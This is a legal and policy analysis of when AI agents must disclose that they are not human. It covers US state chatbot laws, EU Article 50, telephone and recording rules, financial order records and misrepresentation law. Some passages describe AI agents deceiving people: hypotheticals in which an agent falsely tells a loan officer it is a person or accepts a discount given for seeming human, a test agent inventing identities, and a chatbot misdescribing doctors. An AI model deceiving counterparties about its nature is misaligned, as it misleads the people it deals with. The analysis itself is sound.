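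AB 1609 protects natural persons with a California account address, but it exempts lines meant only for business customers. Whether it protects someone buying for an employer therefore depends on the channel. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, objected to this in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), arguing that the same employee could be outside the law on a dedicated support line and inside it on a shared website. The legislature kept the distinction. The group also complained about cost, which seems fair for the parts of the law that make companies provide human staff and limit waiting times, but identifying a chatbot costs almost nothing on either channel.

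Maine's simpler statute, *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), covers anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to do business with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer might believe that a human is taking part, the user must give clear and conspicuous notice that no human is. The rule covers spoken and written conversations and companies of any size. Intent does not matter, so the seller behind "Emma" breaks this law even if everything the chatbot wrote about the product was true. A violation also violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, so the attorney general can sue, as can a consumer who loses money on a purchase. In the attorney general's suits, penalties for an intentional violation can reach $10,000.

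From July 1, 2027, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) applies almost the same test, but to far fewer commercial dealings. It covers services open to the general public that mainly simulate human conversation. It excludes tools that are marketed mainly to businesses, used by a business solely for customer service, or confined to a narrow topic. It would therefore cover a general-purpose chatbot but not a bank's account helpline. Minors get more protection, through either a permanent label or a notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek $1,000 or more per violation, up to $500,000 per operator.

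Utah mainly requires disclosure on request. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the individual makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. "Am I talking to a person?" would qualify, but "You sound strange today" probably would not.

In Utah, members of regulated occupations, such as accountants, must disclose their use of AI in high-risk interactions without being asked. These interactions mainly involve sensitive data and advice that people rely on for important decisions, including financial ones. The chapter published by the Utah Legislature (2025) requires a spoken notice at the start of a spoken interaction and a written notice before a written one. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A safe harbor in the Utah Legislature's *Utah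 Code Ann. § 13-77-104* (2026) prevents enforcement against anyone whose system clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of an interaction and throughout it.

| Trigger | Where it applies | Who gets protection | When an agent may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely misunderstanding | Maine; Nebraska from July 2027; large companies under California's AB 1609 | Consumers in Maine; users of general chatbots in Nebraska; customers in California | When a reasonable person would not take it for a human |
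| A direct question | Utah, outside high-risk regulated services | Individuals in consumer transactions | Until someone clearly asks |
| Intent to deceive | California's SB 1001 | People and companies that a bot contacts online | When its user does not mean to deceive them about the content to win a sale or a vote |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act resembles laws that require disclosure when people are likely to mistake an AI for a human, but it reverses the burden of proof. The duty to disclose applies unless the provider can show that people would obviously know they are dealing with an AI.

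Intent is hard to prove because a prosecutor has to establish what the bot's owner was thinking. A duty to disclose only when asked helps people who already have doubts and lenders who routinely ask every caller, but it doesn't protect someone who is completely taken in and so never asks. A rule that applies whenever people are likely to mistake an AI for a human requires neither proof of intent nor a suspicious listener, and it covers more agents as the technology improves. In Maine, an agent with a flat, robotic voice might not now have to disclose that it is an AI, but might have to after its next upgrade, even if the law stays the same.

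Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a general duty to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, but legislators replaced the Act before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, instead covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Its main elements are notices to consumers, disclosures after an adverse outcome, and limited rights, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). An agent that helps decide whether someone gets a loan could fall under these rules, but one that only books a car service probably would not. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark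 AI Act With New Framework*.

### Telephone calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", also applies to AI agents that phone people in the United States. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the Act. The Wired article quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee links this ruling to calls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary. The ruling also covers an honest sales agent with an invented voice, because it is not limited to cloned voices or fraud.

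A caller generally needs prior consent to use an AI-generated voice on a call to a mobile phone, and the FCC's rules require written consent for marketing calls. Marketing calls to home lines also need consent, but calls to business landlines generally do not. The caller must name the business or person responsible for the message at its start. Recipients of unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so a campaign of 10,000 unlawful calls could cost $5 million or more.

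None of this tells the listener that the caller is software. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to mention AI when they asked for consent and again at the start of each AI-generated call, but it had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The ruling on artificial voices had also become less secure, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A court could now decide for itself whether an AI agent's live conversation involves an artificial voice, although the ordinary meaning of the words suggests that it does.

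The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule also requires sales callers to promptly identify the seller, explain that the call is about a sale and describe what is for sale, but it exempts most calls between businesses. US telephone rules therefore require disclosure of who is responsible for a call, Maine's statute requires disclosure that no human is speaking, and only the EU guidelines call for both.

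### Recording and AI notetakers

An AI agent has to process what the other side says and often stores the audio or a transcript, so its owner may need consent to record. US federal law and many states, including Maine and Texas, allow recording if one party to the conversation agrees. California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied that requirement to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California. France makes it a crime to record private or confidential speech without the speaker's consent.

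A notice such as "This call may be recorded" at the start of a call is usually enough to establish consent to recording, since courts tend to treat someone who hears it and keeps talking as having agreed. But it cannot replace an AI notice, because it does not disclose that the caller is software.

AI notetakers raise the same issue in meetings where every speaker is human. These programs join a video call, or run on one participant's computer, and produce a transcript or summary. According to the European Commission, the duty in Article 50(1) does not cover transcription tools, because they do not converse with anyone. A notetaker that answered participants' questions in the chat could be covered. The law on recording and personal data still applies to a silent one.

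US plaintiffs have turned to wiretapping law. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleged that the company's notetaker, without asking him, recorded a meeting he attended, and that Otter used such recordings to train its software. He argues that the host cannot consent for the other people in the meeting.

Courts also disagree on whether the software company counts as an outsider to the conversation. Some judges have treated a vendor that only records for a participant like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a case proceed over Google software that listened to customer service calls for companies such as Verizon. The judge found it enough, at that stage, to allege that Google could use the data for its own purposes. A fund that runs a notetaker on expert calls should therefore check what the vendor may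 do with the recordings, in addition to telling the expert about the notetaker.

### One agent, three calls

Suppose a finance company in New York builds an AI agent that phones people to offer credit, speaks in a natural voice, and records every call.

The agent first calls a corporate treasurer in Paris. Article 50 applies because the treasurer is a natural person and the agent's output reaches someone in the EU. The European Commission would not hold a foreign provider to the duty solely because of incidental or unforeseeable use in Europe, but this company chose to call Paris. As the provider, the company must make the agent disclose at the start that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, that it is acting for the finance company. The company should also obtain the treasurer's consent to the recording. If it had bought the agent from a vendor and run it unchanged, the Article 50 duty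 would normally fall on the vendor.

Next the agent calls a consumer in Maine about a personal loan. Its voice could make a reasonable person think that a human is speaking, so the company has to notify the consumer that the caller is not human. Because the call is marketing in an artificial voice, the company also needed the consumer's written consent before calling. The agent has to name the company and say that it is selling credit. It may record the call without asking, because Maine requires only one party's consent and the company has given its own.

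Finally, the agent calls the finance director of a company in Texas. The state's AI statute, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell the people they serve when they are interacting with AI, but does not require this of a private company calling another. The federal consent requirement applies if the director answers on a mobile phone, but generally not on an office landline. Either way, the agent must name the responsible company. It could then negotiate a credit line worth millions of dollars without revealing that it is software, as long as it did not commit fraud or misrepresentation.

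A phone number is poor evidence of where someone is, since people keep their mobile numbers when they move. A company that calls people in many jurisdictions would find it easier to use the Paris disclosure on every call than to sort its contacts by location.

### When a consumer's agent misleads a business

A consumer in Maine could have an agent phone an internet provider to bargain over a bill, as Grok Bot did with Comcast, but set it up to pass as human. Maine's law would not protect the provider's representative, who is at work and so is not a consumer. Utah's duty to answer questions applies only to suppliers, and AB 1609 applies only to large businesses, so neither would cover a customer in those states who did the same. SB 1001 protects companies, but only online and only against someone who intends to deceive them about the content of the communication.

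Nebraska's law is harder to classify. It will require disclosure when a reasonable person "interacting with" a covered service would be misled, and that person might be an employee who answers an agent's call. But the law excludes a chat feature within an application that is not itself a conversational service, so whether it applies would depend largely on how the maker designed the product. Federal telephone rules require the agent to name whoever is responsible for the call. If the business answers on a mobile phone, as many sole traders do, the caller may also need prior consent.

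The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but only from the duties of deployers. Article 50 closes most of this gap by binding the provider, so the company that sells the agent still has to build in the disclosure. Regulating providers also seems more practical, because a few dozen companies can add an opening disclosure that users cannot remove, whereas no authority could police millions of customers haggling over their bills. The rule would work less well against someone who assembled an agent at home. Suppliers of free components that are not complete AI systems have no duty under Article 50, and a market surveillance authority is unlikely to pursue a private individual.

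One argument for leaving the gap open is that consumer law exists because companies usually know more than their customers and write the contracts. A large company can also decide for itself whether to accept calls from agents. The Business Software Alliance makes the related point that firms often settle the terms of customer support with each other by contract. But a small restaurant owner who holds a table for an unknown caller has no contract with the caller and no legal department. The size of the two parties might be a better dividing line than whether one of them is a business.

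### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a disclosure duty must also be consistent with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to ban it. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo (2019) developed a First Amendment objection to such duties in *Regulating Bot Speech*. A person usually chose to speak through the bot, and that person may have a right to remain anonymous. Enforcing a labeling rule can expose them. If someone reports an account as an unlabeled bot, the human who runs it may have to prove that they are human, and the easiest way is to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo also worried that a system for labeling bots would make it easier for governments to censor them later. In addition, some bots are works of art or satire that depend on the audience not being sure whether they are human.

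The objection is strongest against a law that covers every bot on every subject. California's legislators addressed part of it by dropping an early version of SB 1001 that would have made online platforms act on reports of suspected bots. The objection is weaker against a disclosure duty that applies to sales. US courts allow governments to prohibit misleading commercial speech, and since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) they have been lenient toward rules that require advertisers to state plain facts. "I am an AI" is short and factual, and the company that has to disclose it knows whether it is true. A lender that phones to sell credit already has to name itself, so it could not stay anonymous even without the AI disclosure.

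The law is less settled outside advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against disclosures that California had imposed on pregnancy centers, partly because the state had not justified one of them. A company could argue that an AI label is a real burden, citing the lower earnings of players labeled as AI in Godazgar and colleagues' game. A state could reply that the same result shows why counterparties want to know they are dealing with an AI, and the state seems to have the better argument. Lamo and Calo's point about anonymity remains serious for a person wrongly accused of being a bot. A rule that binds the companies that sell agents, as Article 50 does, largely avoids this problem because an authority can test the product without identifying its users.

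### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that operate nationally would prefer a single national rule to separate state rules, and the federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. The list was to include laws that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

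An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation within the agency's powers or a court ruling, and until then a company still has to comply with the state law. Nebraska passed LB 525 and California passed AB 1609 after the order, so it did not stop states from adding duties, though it may have made some of them more cautious. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts among the signs of concern about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider its law.

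The wording of a federal override would determine which state rules it removes. The executive order exempted child safety laws from the federal legislation it called for, which might spare Nebraska's rules for minors but not its general disclosure duty. Maine's statute also covers "any other computer technology", so under a ban on state rules specific to AI, a company there might no longer have to identify an AI agent as non-human but still have to identify a scripted program.

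## What exchanges, brokers and issuers must be told

Financial firms have older duties to declare automation, which don't depend on what happens to those state laws. Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, has required electronic orders to carry a label showing whether a person or a program submitted them. The exchange receives the label, and the regulator can request it, but the trader on the other side never sees it. Brokers and companies that sell shares must also collect information about the people they deal with, mostly to find out who is responsible for an account or investment, and seldom whether a human is present.

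### The European order record

*Directive 2014/65/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), known as MiFID II, is the main EU statute on trading. Article 48(10) requires an exchange to be able to identify which orders came from algorithmic trading, which algorithm created each order and who initiated it. The exchange's members, the banks and brokers that may send it orders, supply this information by flagging their orders. Regulators can request it from the exchange.

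Trading is algorithmic if a program sets some feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing, with little or no human involvement. A program that only chooses which exchange to use does not count. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, confirmed in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) that software counts if it manages an order automatically. Someone who types in a large order and lets the broker's software release it in small pieces is therefore trading algorithmically.

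*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (European Commission, 2017) lists what an exchange must record about each order. Firms report completed transactions by the end of the next working day, but exchanges and firms keep order records themselves for five years in case a regulator asks for them (European Commission, 2016). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (European Commission, 2017) requires algorithms to be identified because a person or algorithm that makes investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse. Each firm gives its algorithms their own codes and must use them consistently. A firm must also be able to withdraw its orders in an emergency, which works only if it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is behind an order (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017).

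### One order from a language model

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a dedicated trading account. Its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without the customer's confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

Suppose a European broker offers the same service to Anna, who lives in Lyon. She tells her agent to invest €10,000 in companies that supply data centers. Overnight the agent reads the news and, without asking her, sends the broker an order to buy 500 shares at up to €20 each. The broker's software picks an exchange and passes the order on. The table shows the first eight fields of the exchange's record of the order. The last column shows how those fields would look if the order came from an agent that the broker itself runs to manage Anna's money.

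| Field | Anna's own agent | The broker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Member that submitted the order | The broker's company code | The same |
| 2. Whether the client used the member's direct electronic access to the exchange | False | False |
| 3. Client | Anna's national identifier | The same |
| 4. Person or algorithm within the member that made the investment decision | Blank | The broker's code for the agent |
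| 5. Person or algorithm within the member responsible for execution | The broker's code for its routing software | The same |
| 6. Another member that routed the order | Blank | Blank |
| 7. Trading capacity | "Any other capacity", since the broker is not trading for itself | The same |
| 8. Whether the order is part of market making | False | False |

Field 4 is blank in the first case because no person or system at the broker decided to buy. The record looks the same as it would if Anna had typed the order herself. The broker's own order record would not show the difference either, because *ANNEX II Content and format of order records*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has the same field with the same exception.

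This makes sense as a way of assigning responsibility. Anna chose the agent, the regulator can find her, and Robinhood's terms also treat every decision by a customer's agent as the customer's own. But an investigator would learn little from the record about what happened. Even in the last column, the code is only a label that the broker invented. The record does not show which language model chose the shares, what instructions it had, what it read that night or whether a person approved the order. If a false news story prompted the purchase, the investigator could not learn that from the record.

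The bigger gap appears when many agents act alike. If thousands of customers at forty brokers used the same model and it reacted to the same news story, the order records would show thousands of unrelated buyers. In a June letter to the SEC, two members of Congress and five colleagues warned that agents trained on similar data could herd in this way and make prices more volatile (Foster and Sherman, 2026). An investigator could still reconstruct part of what happened from the brokers' connection logs, but would first have to suspect that agents were involved.

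European regulators are unlikely to add a field for customers' agents soon. ESMA decided against changing the order and transaction standards in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS* (2025), preferring to review several overlapping reporting systems together. That review has aimed to make reporting cheaper. According to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, ESMA now proposes that national regulators stop enforcing some existing fields. A 2026 ESMA briefing clarifies what counts as an algorithm, but it concerns trading by investment firms and exchange members.

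### Chicago and Mumbai

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual if an individual enters it directly, by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. An order is automated if software generates or routes it without human intervention, or if a person types it but software manages its release. A trader who uses both methods must mark each order separately. Every order also carries an operator ID. For a manual order, this identifies the person who entered it. A team that runs an automated system can share one ID, but only for automated orders. Firms keep a record of every message for at least five years, with times accurate to the millisecond or better.

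If a customer's agent sends a futures order to CME without asking anyone, the order is plainly automated. The case is less clear if the customer approves each trade, which Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes as the default setting for agents there. The model has chosen what to buy, how much and at what price, and the customer has tapped a screen to approve it. The tap is a human intervention but hardly the direct entry of an order, so two firms could disagree in good faith about whether to mark the order as automated.

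*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from India's regulator, SEBI, covers orders that customers' programs send through a broker's API, the interface for outside software. Each algorithmic order carries an identifier issued by the stock exchange. Customers who write their own programs have to register them through the broker only if the programs exceed a set speed, initially ten orders a second. Slower programs share a generic identifier. If a vendor supplies the algorithm, the broker is the principal and the vendor its agent, so the broker is responsible for what the vendor's software does. Brokers and vendors asked for more time, and SEBI (2025) postponed the start from August to October 2025. It then postponed the start again, and the rules applied to all brokers from April 2026.

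Of the three systems, India's comes closest to recording an agent like Anna's. At ordinary speed the order would carry only the generic identifier, but the exchange would at least know that a customer's program had sent it. However, the system depends on the API, so an agent that clicks through the broker's ordinary website as a person would might not be identified. The definition of automated trading used by India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) was also written for simpler programs, since it describes software that generates orders once "certain specified parameters" are met. A language model told to find promising companies has no such parameters, though it probably still qualifies because nobody enters the order by hand.

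### Whom a broker identifies

In the United States, a broker must obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It must then verify enough of this information to reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is. The customer is whoever opens the account. If an individual later lets a relative or a program place the orders, the rule does not require the broker to identify either one. EU law goes further and requires firms to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and to check that person's authority. This requirement fits AI agents poorly because they aren't people.

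So a broker can comply fully and still not know who or what is operating an account. Criminals exploit this gap. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, saw a notable increase over the past year in accounts hijacked with stolen credentials. Some thieves used the logins of brokers' own staff, which open every account the employee handles, to push up the prices of small stocks. Deepfakes can also defeat the document check when an account is opened.

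Robinhood learns more than the identification rule requires. A customer must authenticate the agent and give it a separate account, the only one in which it can trade. The broker can therefore tell the agent's orders from those the customer places in other accounts. But this separation comes from Robinhood's design, and a customer can avoid it by giving an agent the password to an ordinary account.

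### Supervising AI agents at brokers

The usual rules apply when a broker itself uses AI, and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes them as technologically neutral. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. If the firm relies on generative AI for supervision, its procedures may need to address the model's accuracy and reliability. FINRA's communications rule requires messages to customers to be fair, balanced and not misleading, whether an employee or a chatbot wrote them.

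The communications rule is hard to apply to chatbots. It treats a message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a retail communication, which a senior employee must usually approve in advance. A chatbot writes each reply for one customer, so each reply may reach too few people to count as a retail communication, even though the same system may talk to thousands of people a day. Supervisors can't approve replies before the chatbot writes them, so they have to test the system and sample its conversations instead.

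The 2025 report lists risks specific to AI agents, which may act without human approval, exceed their authority, expose sensitive data or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. FINRA suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, which would supply much of what was missing from Anna's order record. But regulators had not decided whether prompts are business records that brokers must keep, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (July 2026). Until they decide, brokers may differ in whether they keep the instructions behind an agent's mistake.

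On January 27, 2026, FINRA executive Ruppert described the kinds of agents that brokers were beginning to explore in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, including agents that talk with people and agents that choose and carry out trades. Ruppert wrote that the post created no new requirements. FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, was more cautious about access. According to Almazora's summary, its suggested practices include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. By then, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

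FINRA suggests that brokers keep their own agents away from their trading systems, but a broker that does this may still let customers connect agents it has never tested. FINRA also requires the people who design a broker's own stock-trading algorithms to register and pass an exam, but this doesn't extend to the developer of a model that a customer brings. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to clarify by July 31 whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) raises the related question of whether a fully autonomous system that recommends or places trades is giving investment advice. A broker's disclaimers cannot settle this, and if the answer is yes, someone may owe the customer an adviser's duties.

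Neither the 2025 list of agent risks nor Ruppert's post mentions that a customer might mistake an agent for a person. A chatbot that signed its messages as an invented human adviser would risk breaking the rule against misleading communications. It is less clear that the rule would cover a chatbot that gave accurate answers but never disclosed that it was a chatbot.

### Companies that talk to investors

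Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars US-listed companies from giving important news to favored investors first. It covers material, unpublished information that a company gives to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders likely to trade on it. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate, or promptly, normally within 24 hours, if it is accidental. It may share the information privately with someone who has expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

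An AI agent listening to a public webcast raises no difficulty, because everyone hears the same thing. But a fund might send an agent to a private call in which the company's finance chief accidentally reveals that a major customer has canceled its orders. Regulation FD does not mention software, but the sensible reading is that the fund has received the news, because the agent reports to it, and that the company must publish it just as if a person had been listening.

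The company needs to know whom the agent works for. If the agent names no principal, the company can't tell whether the rule covers the recipient, and has nobody to hold to a promise of confidentiality. An AI notetaker can cause a similar problem even when a fund's analyst attends in person. The fund may have promised to keep the conversation secret, while the notetaker's vendor stores the transcript and has promised the company nothing. The company could require the fund's promise to cover the fund's software suppliers, or ask the analyst to switch off the notetaker.

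An impostor who poses as an analyst may be neither a market professional nor a shareholder. The rule might then not require the company to publish what it told them, even though they probably intend to trade on it. A company that discovered the deception would be unwise to rely on this technicality and stay silent.

Companies may also use their own agents to answer investors' questions. If an agent gives one analyst an unpublished sales figure, the company has made a selective disclosure, much as if an employee had done it. How fast the company must publish the figure depends on whether the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and unpublished. The test was designed for human speakers, so the SEC would probably have to ask what the people who gave the agent access to the figure knew. A company can avoid most of this risk by giving the agent only published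 documents.

### Checking wealth without checking identity

Rule 506(c) lets a company advertise a private sale of shares to the public, but every buyer must be an accredited investor, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. Individuals generally qualify with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. *When the Investor on the Screen Isn't Real* (Walter, 2026) describes a less intrusive way to verify investors' status, which SEC staff accepted in a March 2025 letter. A minimum investment of $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for an entity, together with certain written statements from the investor, can be enough if the letter's other conditions are met.

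Walter, a lawyer who advises startups, points out that a large payment is good evidence that an investor has money but does not establish who the investor is. He imagines an investor who appears on a video call with a generated face and voice, signs the statements in someone else's name, and sends the money from what seems to be the right account. The startup may have satisfied the wealth check without knowing who its new shareholder is. The money could be stolen, and its owner may want it back. A large stake adds a legal risk, because a shareholder with 20% of the votes and certain past convictions can make the company ineligible to use the rule.

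Walter's distinction is sound, but the article names no startup that this has happened to. Its main example is the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred about $25 million in January 2024 after a video meeting with deepfaked colleagues. Those criminals wanted to take money out, whereas a fake investor has to put at least $200,000 in. This makes the scheme unattractive to ordinary thieves and more plausible for someone who needs to launder money or hide ownership. An honest investor who uses an AI agent to fill in the forms is much less of a problem, since the investor is still the buyer.

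### Prediction markets and crypto exchanges

Bots trade openly on prediction markets, where people trade event contracts that typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest such markets, publish APIs so that customers can connect programs, as do crypto exchanges such as Coinbase. Binance, another crypto exchange, also offers customers ready-made bots. Such exchanges generally link each program's access key to an account and hold the account's owner responsible for what the program does. They limit how fast it may send requests and ban manipulation, such as trading with oneself to fake activity, whether by hand or by bot. Other traders usually see prices and quantities but not whether an order was automated.

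In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and event contracts, proposed a stricter rule that would have made some automated traders register. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and instead adopted principles that require exchanges to control the risks of all electronic orders, however they originate.

CME Group's *Point of Order Origination* explains that, for its new event swaps, the exchange immediately rejects any order whose location code is for a restricted jurisdiction. The same page describes an indicator that records whether an order was manual or automated, but the exchange accepts both. Almazora reports that FINRA's main worry about event contracts is insider trading by brokers' employees, rather than bots.

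Decentralized crypto exchanges, which are programs on a blockchain, have no comparable record. They carry out any trade with a valid digital signature from a wallet. Nobody opens an account, so there is no customer to identify and no operator to be told that trading is automated. Regulators have looked instead at the websites and apps people use to reach these exchanges. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) covers an April staff statement on when providers of these interfaces for crypto securities must register as brokers. Registration could give a regulator a firm to question, but an agent can bypass the interface by sending its trades directly to the blockchain.

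### Whether the other trader should be told

Europe has tried a weak form of public label under MiFID II. When the rules took effect, published reports of share trades were to include an algorithmic flag. A trade counts as algorithmic if an algorithm submitted at least one of the two matched orders, according to documentation from OnixS, which makes software for connecting to exchanges. Finextra's *Don’t be fooled by statistics*, written before the first reports came in, predicted that close to 100% of trades would therefore carry the flag. A label on nearly every trade gives traders almost no information. This one also appeared only after the trade and did not show which side had used an algorithm.

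Labeling each order before it trades would be more informative but also more harmful. A pension fund that wants to sell two million shares usually has an algorithm sell them in small pieces, so that other traders don't notice and lower their bids. If those traders could filter out orders typed by hand, they would find the fund's orders more easily, and the people whose savings it manages would get a worse price. Labels would also show which orders come from humans. Professional trading firms already pay US brokers for the chance to trade with amateurs, who seldom know something the professionals don't. Orders marked "human" would therefore be valuable, and bot owners would have a reason to hire people to submit their orders by hand.

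The case for labels is stronger in thin markets. Someone considering a bet on a small election contract might stay out if they knew that all the other offers came from programs that react to news within a fraction of a second. But they could learn this from a general notice that most trading in the contract is automated, without labels on individual orders. The experiments on bubbles also tested such general notices and found mixed effects. Exchanges that collect an automation indicator could publish the overall percentage of automated trading at little cost.

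*Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, argues that EU law wrongly assumes that algorithmic trading has meaningfully added to the risk of manipulation. It also disputes the assumption that simple execution algorithms are less risky than others. If the first argument is right, there is less reason to warn traders about algorithms. The private record would still be useful for finding and stopping programs that malfunction, and the second argument suggests that the record should include simple programs too.

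In an anonymous order book, it is better to keep the labels private and improve what they record. Europe could start by marking orders from customers' own agents, as India has done. Negotiated trades are different. Bond dealers often quote prices to clients in a chat window, where a client may reveal how urgently they need to sell, and an undisclosed AI agent on the dealer's side could exploit that. For clients in the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act generally covers such an agent already.

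## When no disclosure rule applies: fraud, misrepresentation and contract

Outside the EU, a company negotiating through an AI agent often has no specific duty to disclose it, as in the call to the Texas finance director. The general law of fraud, misrepresentation and contract still applies. Courts developed that law for dealings between people, and the outcome mostly depends on whether one side misled the other about something that mattered.

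Take again the manufacturer whose AI agent negotiates a $2 million loan by email, and suppose that the loan officer works in a US state with no disclosure statute. Everything the agent writes about the company's finances is true, and the company will repay. The conversation could go in three ways:

- The flat denial: the lender refuses to negotiate with software, so the officer asks whether a person is writing. The agent answers yes. They agree on 8% interest, the rate the lender gives any borrower with similar accounts.
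- The uncorrected assumption: the officer never asks, but remarks that it is a relief to deal with a person for once, and takes a quarter of a percentage point off the rate. The agent thanks him and accepts. The discount is worth $5,000 in the first year.
- The routine quote: the officer never asks, and offers 8% from a price list that applies to everyone, software included.

### When silence counts as misrepresentation

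The flat denial contains a misrepresentation, which is a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. To win damages for fraud in the United States, the lender would generally have to show that the statement was material, that whoever was responsible for it knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, that relying on it was justified, and that it caused a loss. The lender would struggle to prove a loss, since it got its normal rate from a borrower who pays. It may still be able to cancel the contract, because most courts allow that without proof of financial loss.

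Knowledge can also be hard to prove, because an agent may claim to be human without being told to, as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test invented identities. An owner who had no reason to expect this has not committed fraud. An owner who has seen the agent do it before and leaves it running is probably reckless, which is enough for fraud. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 is stricter. The owner owes damages for a loss unless it can prove that it reasonably believed the statement, and a company would struggle to prove that it believed its own software was a person.

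According to DLA Piper (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held two doctors who manage a cosmetic treatment company responsible for its chatbot's statements, rejecting the excuse that the chatbot had made them. The chatbot had allegedly described both doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine.

Silence is usually lawful. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a 1942 Massachusetts case, a bank sold a house without mentioning its termites. The buyer lost under a rule of "nonliability for bare nondisclosure."

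Section 551 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, lists five situations in which someone must speak up:

- The parties have a relationship of trust, such as adviser and client.
- A statement would mislead without further facts.
- New information has made an earlier statement untrue or misleading.
- Someone is about to rely on a false statement that the speaker never expected to influence a deal.
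- The other side is mistaken about a fact basic to the transaction, and would reasonably expect to be told because of the relationship, trade custom or other circumstances.

The lender's uncorrected assumption that the agent was human might fall under the rule on misleading statements if the agent signed its emails "Daniel, finance team". If the agent used only the company's name, the lender would have to rely on the rule on basic facts, and would probably fail. The Restatement's commentary separates basic facts, which are part of what the parties are dealing in, from facts that merely make a deal more attractive. The borrower's solvency is basic to a loan, but whether a person or an AI writes its emails is not. On a paid expert call, the buyer is paying for a person's memory, so an AI "expert" would have to disclose that it is an AI even if nobody asked.

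English law also starts from a right to stay silent. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), where a buyer wanted old oats and received new ones, the judges held that a seller may keep quiet while a buyer deceives himself about the quality of the goods. But conduct can amount to a statement. In *Spice Girls v Aprilia* (2002), a pop group's company took part in a scooter advertisement featuring all five members, although it knew that one intended to leave. The Court of Appeal held that by taking part, the company implied that it knew of no member who intended to leave. Similarly, an AI agent that clears its throat or mentions its weekend implies that it is human. It is less clear whether an agent implies this by thanking an officer who has just called it a person.

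### What makes the fact material

Under the traditional American test, a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener cares about it.

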